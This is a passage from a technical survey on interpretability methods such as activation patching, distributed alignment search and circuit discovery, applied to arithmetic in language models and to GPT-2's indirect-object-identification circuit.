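Trying every set is impossible, since even the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 form 2¹⁴⁴ sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore built JuntaLearner, which learns which sets to try. Each head has a score that determines how often the program includes it in a set. The program draws sets, patches them, and raises the scores of heads that belong to sets with large effects. It begins with large sets, which can detect heads that matter only together, and then shrinks them to isolate the important heads.

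One study compared methods on 15 combinations of model and task, including two-digit addition. It measured how much performance dropped after patching the circuit with corrupted activations. A second measure subtracted the average drop on other tasks from this figure, to penalise circuits made of general-purpose heads. The best possible score on both measures is 1.

| Method | Effect of removal | Effect minus damage to other tasks |
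|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The two baselines rank heads by signed scores, which worked better for them than ranking by size alone. JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient estimate, but its average lead over patching one head at a time is negligible. Its practical advantage is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B it took 14–16 minutes for the slowest task, against 97 minutes for patching every head. Starting with large sets improved the scores on all three models. Holding all available witnesses fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved the score that subtracts damage to other tasks but lowered both faithfulness and the effect of removal. For most experiments, ablating plausible groups of heads is therefore a sensible first step, and holding later components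 fixed is worth the extra work when an important head seems to have no effect.

### Variables in a subspace that a researcher can find

Even a well-chosen component may store several variables across the same neurons. Suppose two neurons store the units digit s of a sum and the carry c as s + c and s − c. For 555+448, where s = 3 and c = 1, they hold (4, 2). For 555+444, where s = 9 and c = 0, they hold (9, 9). Removing only the carry from the first question should give (3, 3). Copying the value along the direction (1, −1) from the second question does this, because the difference between the neurons depends only on c. Copying either neuron instead would not work, because each one mixes both variables.

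Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds such directions by training:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a location in the model, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Rotate the activation at that location with a matrix, which gives it new coordinates. Reserve the first k for the variable.
3. Run the model on an original question and a donor question, and rotate both activations. Copy the first k coordinates from the donor, rotate back, and let the model finish.
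4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the matrix by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay the same.
5. After training, repeat the swap on new pairs and report how often the output matches the prediction. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

With k = 1, the matrix comes down to a single direction v of length one, and the patch is:

patched activation = a + (v · a_donor − v · a) v

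DAS can find variables that patching whole heads would miss. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used it to look for name position in GPT-2, which is whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached 70% accuracy. When they trained a direction on each of that layer's heads separately, every head scored 0%, and the two heads that earlier work had singled out scored less than 20% together. The signal seems to depend on many heads. Wu and colleagues often see higher accuracies elsewhere, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca.

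A rotation is a linear map, so DAS can find a variable only if the model stores it in a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, allows any reversible map between activations and variables, linear or not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm perfectly, under fairly weak conditions. Roughly, different inputs must produce different activations, and the activations must be able to produce every output.

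Even a network with random weights usually gives each addition question its own activation, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the question from that activation, compute the carry and put it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can output an activation that leads to the predicted answer. In that case the map has done the arithmetic, and the perfect score is not evidence of how the network adds.

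Sutter and colleagues showed this in practice with language models that had random weights and so could not identify indirect objects. Non-linear maps still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on that task. The researchers also repeated an earlier DAS study in which the first layer had matched the proposed algorithms better than later layers. With more powerful maps, the difference disappeared. As language models were trained, however, simpler maps became enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map needed does give some information about what the model has learned.

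If the map is restricted to rotations, the search can fail, so success is stronger evidence. A rotation can add and subtract values that are already in the activation, but it can't check whether a sum reaches 10. If a carry turns up in a rotated coordinate and controls the answer on new questions, the network has probably computed it. But a linear search may miss a variable that the network does compute, because the encoding may be non-linear. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a simple map that may miss a variable and a complex one that may fit anything.

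Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that non-linear projections brought significant gains in a contest to locate causal variables. The contest's private test data guards against memorised pairs, but it can't by itself show whether the extra accuracy came from the model or from the projection. A useful control is to train the same kind of projection on a copy of the model with random weights. If it scores nearly as well there, the original result is not evidence about what the trained model computes.

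### States the model could reach

Any patch that changes only part of an activation combines values from two runs, and there may be no input that produces the combination. With addition modulo 113, a researcher can check by running every input and looking for a similar activation, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate the danger using a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden layer has three units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

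Patching the third unit from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5 as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two units also gives 5. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, and the patch turns this into an increase of 2 in each. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch has used variation in a disconnected unit to activate a dormant one, so a researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the first two units carry the signal.

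Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. They used DAS to find one direction for name position in layer 8's MLP and another in the residual stream. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing. An MLP in GPT-2 compresses 3,072 values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output of the weights that follow. The researchers removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the following weights' output, then patched again. In the table, a reduction of 100% removes the model's preference for the correct name, and a reduction above 100% reverses it.

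| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP layer has a substantial effect, yet patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. Without the ignored part, the direction in the MLP layer also loses most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the MLP layer holds two signals about name position that cancel each other, because the same would have to be true of many MLP layers.

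Wu and colleagues, who include several of the inventors of DAS, object to calling such results illusions. They argue that a good representation can include dimensions that later weights ignore, because activations naturally vary in those dimensions too. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which both sides accept as a good direction. Removing the part that later weights ignore changes this direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a good direction.

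That calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so it doesn't distinguish the two in this network. This happens because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and removing the ignored part of any other direction leaves that one. The small network is useful for showing how the problem arises but poorly suited to trying out the test.

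The reply is stronger on the GPT-2 evidence. Wu and colleagues interpret a change in 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They also warn that a percentage reduction in the logit difference can look impressive when the two names start out almost equally likely. For example, a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the logit difference by about 50%. That warning does not apply here, because the starting logit difference averaged about 3.5. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial shifts matter because several components often contribute to one signal, and three such shifts together would change the answer.

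Wu and colleagues also criticise the factual-recall experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Training this way may produce a direction that only returns the donor's answer, so DAS needs many training pairs and separate test pairs.

Both sides accept that the labels in the small network depend on the choice of coordinates, and that after a suitable rotation the misleading direction acts as the third unit. Even the accepted patch produced (1, 0, 5), a state that no input can produce, so an unreachable state is a reason to investigate a result but not enough to reject it. A clearer warning sign is when a direction has a large effect but the component containing it has none as a whole.

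### When several explanations pass

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every alternative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a study by Méloux and others, who checked all the candidate explanations for small networks that compute Boolean functions. They found several error-free circuits in one network, several interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

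Better tests resolve some of this ambiguity. Lepori and colleagues could distinguish a² − b² from (a+b)(a−b) because the two methods use different intermediate variables. Other ambiguity comes from the model itself. If a model has two interchangeable carry heads, A and B, a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both reproduce the answer, and no experiment could show that one of them is the real circuit.

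It is reasonable to repeat the search and report what the circuits share, but keeping only the parts found in every circuit discards too much. The circuit with only head A and the circuit with only head B have neither head in common. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Using the connections found in at least three conditions brought accuracy almost up to that of the full circuits.

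Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that authors should say openly what their conclusions depend on. High faithfulness or a large patching effect shows what happened when the researchers intervened. It doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is the only way to explain the result. For activation patching, Lin and Liu name three assumptions that authors usually leave unstated: the circuit includes all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. They ask authors to do five things:

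1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

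An audit intended to show that the problem is widespread examined ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. A larger audit of 30 papers found no such sections either, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed a section in the main text. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point, even though it relied on one coder and the papers were not a random sample.

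A researcher who claims that certain heads deliver the carry in an adder might assume that no other component can deliver it. They could test this by ablating all of those heads together on questions with long carry cascades. If the model still answered correctly, the heads might well deliver the carry in normal operation, but the researcher could no longer claim that the model needs them.

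## Applying the methods to arithmetic inside large language models

A pretrained language model learns arithmetic while being trained to predict general text. Researchers can still generate sums and compute the answers, but the model gets some of them wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on every addition of two numbers below 100 in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Studies of such models usually keep only the questions the model answers correctly, so their findings describe successful calculations.

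Tokenization also changes the task. Llama-3.1-8B has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so it outputs the whole answer to 347+231 in one step, whereas a small addition transformer writes 5, then 7, then 8. An algorithm for writing digits in order therefore has no direct counterpart in Llama, though the model could still compute the digits separately internally.

### The route from the operands to the answer

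Stolfo and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to trace arithmetic through models of this kind. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA that had further training on arithmetic. A typical question was "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", which followed two solved examples. They patched one attention or MLP layer at a time, at a single token, from a donor question into a second question with different numbers, and measured how far the probabilities moved towards the donor's answer:

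effect = ½ × [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

Here r is the donor's answer, r′ is the second question's answer, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. If a patch raises r from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers r′ from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. Zhang and Nanda warned that dividing by tiny probabilities can exaggerate differences between layers, but Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with log probabilities.

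In GPT-J, patches had large effects in the first MLP layer at the operand tokens and, at the last token, in attention layers 11–18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. This suggests that early layers process the operands, attention moves information about them to the last token, and late MLP layers at that token turn it into an answer.

Late MLP layers could have a large effect because they hold the answer or just because they hold the operands. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues patched activations between questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Patching a layer that holds only the answer should then have no effect. The table gives the share of the total MLP effect, on a logarithmic scale, that came from the second half of the layers at the last token.

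| Model | Different answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |

The formula may exaggerate this drop. When r and r′ are the same number, it reduces to ½ × (P\*/P + P/P\* − 2), which shrinks small effects more than large ones. But the early MLP layers at the operand tokens kept a high effect in the same-answer test, so the late layers do behave differently from the early ones.

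Two comparison tasks tested whether the route is specific to arithmetic. In the first, the model had to retrieve a number from the prompt, as in "Paul has 4 apples and 7 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The late MLP layers accounted for only 8.7% of the effect, so their role in arithmetic goes beyond outputting numbers. In the second, the model answered factual questions, such as which country has Paris as its capital, and the layers' share was 4.2%.

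The researchers also compared the 400 most influential neurons in layer 19 across tasks. Sums written in digits and sums written in words shared 50% of these neurons, while sums and number retrieval shared 22–23%. Sums and facts shared 9–10%, roughly the overlap expected by chance.

The late MLP effect also seems to be larger when a model can do the calculation. Pythia-2.8B did poorly on questions with three operands, and its late MLP layers accounted for 13.5% of the effect. After further training raised its accuracy to about 40%, they accounted for 24.7%. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, report a similar contrast between models. In GPT-NeoX-20B, which adds well, attention layers brought in the operands and MLP layers combined them. They found no such division in GPT-2 XL, which adds badly. Most of their evidence is observational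 and comes from converting intermediate activations into predicted tokens, but they also swapped attention outputs between questions. Replacing the information about the plus sign in one layer lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30 percentage points.

### Many neurons with narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons, mainly in Llama-3-8B, to learn how the late MLP layers produce the answer. Using four-token prompts such as "226−68=", they found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic.

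Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to odd numbers, particular remainders, or an operand within some range. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are too weak to give the answer individually but can produce it together.

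A made-up example shows how this could work for 226−68=158. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer from 140 to 165, a third to even numbers, and a fourth to numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 gets four points, while 148, 153 and 168, for example, each get three.

To test the idea, Nikankin and colleagues automatically assigned neurons to rules, which worked for 91% of the most important neurons, and then ablated all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on questions that matched the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and generally fell less on other questions. In another experiment, they selected the neurons whose rules matched a particular question. Ablating these did much more damage than ablating the same number of neurons whose rules did not match.

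This is good evidence that the rules help produce the answer, but the evidence that they fully explain it is weaker. The reported faithfulness of 0.96 is for the circuit of whole heads and MLP layers, and it measures the right answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, that fraction is 0.95 even though the model answers wrongly. The rules also explain mistakes poorly. Questions the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, and the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker.

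### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began by proposing that the model's activation for a number a is a fixed linear combination of nine values: a itself, plus the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair defines a circle, and the circles and the linear term together form a generalised helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle with period 2 separates odd from even.

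Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the small networks that learned modular addition. For 36+59, the angles with period 10 are 216° and 324°. They sum to 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the angle for numbers ending in 5. With period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the angle for 95. This procedure has no separate carry step. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same angle with period 100, but they differ in the linear term.

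The researchers tested the representation by patching in the fitted helix instead of the real activation. They ran GPT-J on a prompt with the wrong first number, inserted the helix for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. They compared the helix with a polynomial and with the nine directions in which the activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The table gives the best layer for each.

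| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine PCA directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restores the correct answer's logit 86% as much as the real activation does. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no causal effect, so it is unlikely that the curve is just flexible enough to fit anything. The helix does worse than PCA on the last three tasks, so the model's representation of numbers probably contains more than a helix.

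At the last token, a helix for a+b again fits the activations well and has a strong causal effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that represents every number as a helix should represent the answer that way too, whether it computed it by rotation, a lookup table or the Pizza method.

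In their analysis of GPT-J, patching 20 of the 448 attention heads gave 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them, and 11 of the 20 mainly moved the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14–18 then mostly read those two helices and wrote the helix for a+b, which layers 19–27 converted into scores for the answer. The researchers acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines that would turn two helices into one, so the evidence for this rotation is much weaker than the evidence for the helix.

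### Separate digits and rough size

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing*. The method trains a more interpretable component to approximate the model's MLP layers, then traces individual steps of the calculation through the resulting replacement model. In Haiku, one path estimates the rough size of the answer while another computes its last digit.

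For 36+59, *Circuit Tracing* identifies features that detect properties of the operands, features that act as a lookup table for last digits such as 6 and 9, and features that represent properties of the sum, such as being about 92. The lookup gives a sum ending in 5, and combining this with the estimate gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate makes an explicit carry unnecessary as long as it is off by less than 5. These steps come from a replacement model, so they are hypotheses about Haiku that need to be tested by changing Haiku's own activations.

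In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) ran a direct causal test of a related idea, that the model computes units, tens and hundreds in separate groups of neurons. For each digit position, they scored neurons by how well their activations distinguished different additions, such as 7+1 in the units, and grouped the highest-scoring ones. They then replaced one group's activations on one question with its activations on another. For example, replacing the units group's activations on 347+231=578 with those from 261+512=773 should give 573, which is the answer to neither question. The table shows how often the predicted answer replaced the original one.

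| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama-3-70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

A swap rarely changed the other digits to match the donor's answer, so its effect was fairly specific, but it also disrupted the calculation. For units in Llama-3-8B addition, the original answer lost 78.9 percentage points of probability. The predicted answer gained 30.9, other mixtures of the two answers' digits gained 18.2, and the remaining 30 or so went to other outputs. The groups are also very large, covering about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in Llama-3-8B, and the table reports the best of seven selection thresholds for each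 group. These results are better evidence that the models process digits separately than that each digit has a compact circuit.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circular representation with the same period. Setting all 28 neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. Setting the layer's other neurons to zero instead reduced it only to 86%.

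Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Both fit the description of a heuristic neuron and also write to the helix's circle with period 2. Baeumel and colleagues found a similar neuron in their units group and one that responds to answers from 900 to 999 in their hundreds group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits. Their evidence is only a small visual inspection of neurons, but together with the 28 neurons it suggests that a strict choice between heuristics, helices and digits is unnecessary.

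The accounts do make different predictions about carrying. Baeumel and colleagues took 347+231=578 and replaced the units group's activations with those from 347+415=762, where the units carry. If the model computes digits separately and the units group holds only the last digit, the answer should become 572. If the group also sends the carry, the answer should become 582. If the model instead combines a rough size with a last digit, 582 is also more likely, because it is closer to 578 than 572 is. In the experiment, 572 gained clearly more probability than 582.

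This result favours the view that the model handles digits separately, at least for three-digit numbers in Llama-3-8B. However, the researchers chose the neurons using questions without carries, so they may have missed neurons that detect a carry. A better test would select neurons using questions with and without carries, then repeat the swap. Nobody has yet shown which components in these models carry a one from the units to the tens, although researchers tested this variable most directly in small adders.

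Researchers also disagree about whether the whole process should be called an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say it should not, because the rules are numerous, unordered and imperfect, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say it should. The 28 neurons suggest that the rules are better organised than the word "bag" implies, but those neurons belong to one layer of one model, and Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed some neurons with longer periods.

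### When the operands change places

Since a+b equals b+a, we might expect one circuit to handle both. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B. He varied the length of each operand from one to eight digits, which gives 64 types of question, and estimated the importance of about 79,000 connections for each type. He then ranked the connections by importance and correlated the rankings between types.

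With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for belonging together, the 64 types formed about five families:

- both operands have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first operand is longer
- the second operand is longer
- the second operand has a single digit

An eight-digit number plus a three-digit number therefore falls into a different family from the same numbers in reverse order. The model also tends to be more accurate when the longer number comes first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

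The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there is one family, and as the threshold approaches 1, each type of question forms its own. A correlation across all connections also gives the thousands of unimportant ones as much weight as the few that matter. And different connections may carry out the same algorithm, as Sun acknowledges. The accuracy gap shows that Gemma handles the two orders differently, but a single mechanism that works better in one order could also produce it. To show that the mechanisms are separate, a researcher would need to run each family's circuit on the other family's questions, as Rai and colleagues did for their task variants, or swap an intermediate variable between the two orders.

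### From symbols to words

The greater-than task is slightly closer to natural language than sums are. GPT-2 reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Many continuations are right, so researchers compare the total probability of the numbers above 32 with the total for the rest. Hanna, Liu and Variengien described the circuit for this task in 2023. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses the task to test the kind of replacement model described above, because the circuit is well understood and relies heavily on MLP layers. The circuits for sums also rely heavily on MLP layers.

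*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tests whether a model uses the same neurons for a calculation when it is written in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. In three Llama-3 models, the overlap was greatest among the top 50–100 neurons per layer. For calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

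The paper concludes that the failures come from different activation states in a shared circuit. But both runs have the same correct answer, and the copied neurons are in the later layers, where the answer appears, so the patch may just copy a finished answer. That would still show that the formats share a way of representing answers, but it wouldn't explain why the failed run didn't compute the answer itself. Patching from a donor run with different operands and counting how often the donor's answer appears would test this. The neurons' roles also vary between formats. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same rule labels in all three formats, and even for addition the figure was 53.9%.

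Feucht and colleagues provide a more exact test with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle at the token for the month, so one might expect it to find the answer by rotating around that circle, much as the small networks trained on modular addition do.

Asked which month is six months after August, the model instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The researchers used DAS to find the subspace that holds the result in each task, then patched between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". At the best layer, these patches worked about as often as the unpatched model answers month questions correctly. In the opposite direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114.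 These patches gave either the predicted sum or exactly 100 more in over 60% of cases.

Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so if the activation held only the month, the reverse patch would give the same result for both in the addition prompt. It gave 3 and 15 instead, so the activation must hold the sum before the model converts it to a month.

The patches also showed where some errors occurred. When the model gave the wrong month for a question such as "What is twenty months after October?", the activation still held the right sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month. Feucht and colleagues found the same pattern of shared addition for weekdays and hours, but did not work out how the model converts a sum to a month.

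### What survives in a larger model

Matched pairs, patching and same-answer controls needed little change to work on large language models, and they revealed a similar route through models with 2.8 to 20 billion parameters. Researchers can still predict a new answer before patching, as in the example with 573 and 14. But these predictions are correct less often than in small transformers trained on addition, where swapping a carry could flip the right digit every time. When half the patches fail, researchers can't easily tell whether the hypothesis is wrong or the set of chosen neurons is incomplete.

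The method of replacing the whole calculation with formulas has not been extended to large language models. The closest attempt is by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who replaced the inputs of about 4,600 neurons in GPT-J with fitted periodic functions. This gave about 75% of the performance obtained with the real inputs, but it left the attention heads unchanged.

None of these studies found the small adders' chain of resolved carries in a large language model, and Llama does not use rotation modulo 12 for month arithmetic. Periodic representations of numbers also appear in the large models, with periods that suit decimal numbers, but it is still a hypothesis that a trigonometric step combines them.

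## Moving to language tasks with one correct next word

Most text has several acceptable continuations, and no formula gives the right one. Researchers who use activation patching to study how a model handles grammar or meaning therefore build tasks where, as in arithmetic, they know the right answer in advance.

Researchers usually begin with a template, which is a sentence with slots for names, places or objects. If every word that can fill a slot is a single token, a patch at a given position always replaces the same part of the sentence. They then make minimal pairs, in which changing one slot changes the correct next word. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" takes "are", while "The key on the cabinet" takes "is". Finally, they measure the logit difference between those two words. The first phrase could also correctly continue with "were" or "belong", but the logit difference excludes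 those words and shows only whether the model gives "are" a higher logit than "is".

### How GPT-2 picks the right name

In indirect object identification, a model is given a text in which John and Mary go somewhere together, and it should complete "John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built such texts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the smallest GPT-2 gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name on average, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. However, the right name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it required the right name to beat every other token, not only the other name.

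Wang and colleagues' corrupted version kept the template but used three unrelated names, as when Anna and Tom go out together and Peter gives the bag. No name occurs twice, so the sentence doesn't favor a particular answer. Nanda's corrupted version, in which Mary gives the bag, still repeats a name. Patching between his two sentences would miss a component that signals only that some name occurs twice, because both sentences repeat a name.

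GPT-2's algorithm was unknown, but a simple candidate was to find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues then used path patching to work backwards from the output. At the last token, three heads directly raised the logit difference and two lowered it. The three that raised it attended mainly to "Mary" and appeared to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers passed names through each head's weights alone. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

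Four earlier heads direct these three heads, the name movers, to "Mary". When the researchers corrupted what the four sent to the name movers, attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". Tracing the path back further, they found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

| Heads | Where they work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The token after the first "John" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
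| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Signal the repetition by another route, using what the previous-token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | The last token | Read the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | The last token | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | The last token | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
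| Backup name movers | The last token | Copy "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

One experiment closely resembles the tests of a carry. The heads that detect the repetition could pass on either the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where that position was different. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the sentences instead had a different repeated name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% of that drop. The heads therefore mostly pass on the position, a detail the candidate algorithm did not specify.

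### Tests that the circuit passed and failed

The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, although Miller and colleagues later showed how much that figure depends on the procedure. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness, meaning whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. They removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the average logit differences F that remained:

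incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit is complete, removing the same components from the circuit and the full model should worsen both by the same amount. If the circuit includes only one of two interchangeable routes, removing that route leaves it with no way to produce the answer, while the full model still answers correctly through the other route.

| Test | Result |
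|---|---|
| Keep only the circuit | Logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model |
| Remove random sets of heads from both | Small differences between circuit and model |
| Remove a whole class of heads from both | Small differences |
| Search for the sets that make circuit and model differ most | Differences of up to 3.09 |
| Check that each head is needed | Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some setting |

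The search found a clear failure, since 3.09 is 87% of the original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. The easier versions of the test, which removed random sets of heads or whole classes, were still useful. They showed that a simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads was incomplete, even though it matched the model's logit difference about as well as the full circuit did. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads only because knocking out all the name movers reduced the logit difference by just 5%.

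The account also predicts that repeating "Mary" should cause errors if the model rules out whichever name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. This is similar to predicting that a one-layer adder will fail on long carry cascades, but the evidence is weaker because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

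The account also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model needed the first one to do the task. It could still do the task when any one of the later layers was removed, but not when all of them were. The account is therefore much less complete than the formulas that Nanda and colleagues substituted for parts of their modular adder.

### Database queries, brackets and prices

Some tasks combine English input with an answer that a program can check. In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. For example, "Show me the salary from employees" becomes SELECT salary FROM employees. The requests have five levels of difficulty, starting with simple queries like this one and adding sorting, counts and averages, filters, and links between tables. The wording varies separately, with some requests using the exact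 names in the database and others using synonyms such as "earnings" for "salary". A third set, available only at the lowest level, uses freer phrasing.

Each prompt contains a request and a description of the table. Corrupting one item at a time showed that, at the lowest level, a two-layer model took table names from the description and column names from the request. This shortcut worked only because the names matched in both places. Harrasse and colleagues therefore concentrated on the synonym versions, where the model has to connect "earnings" with "salary".

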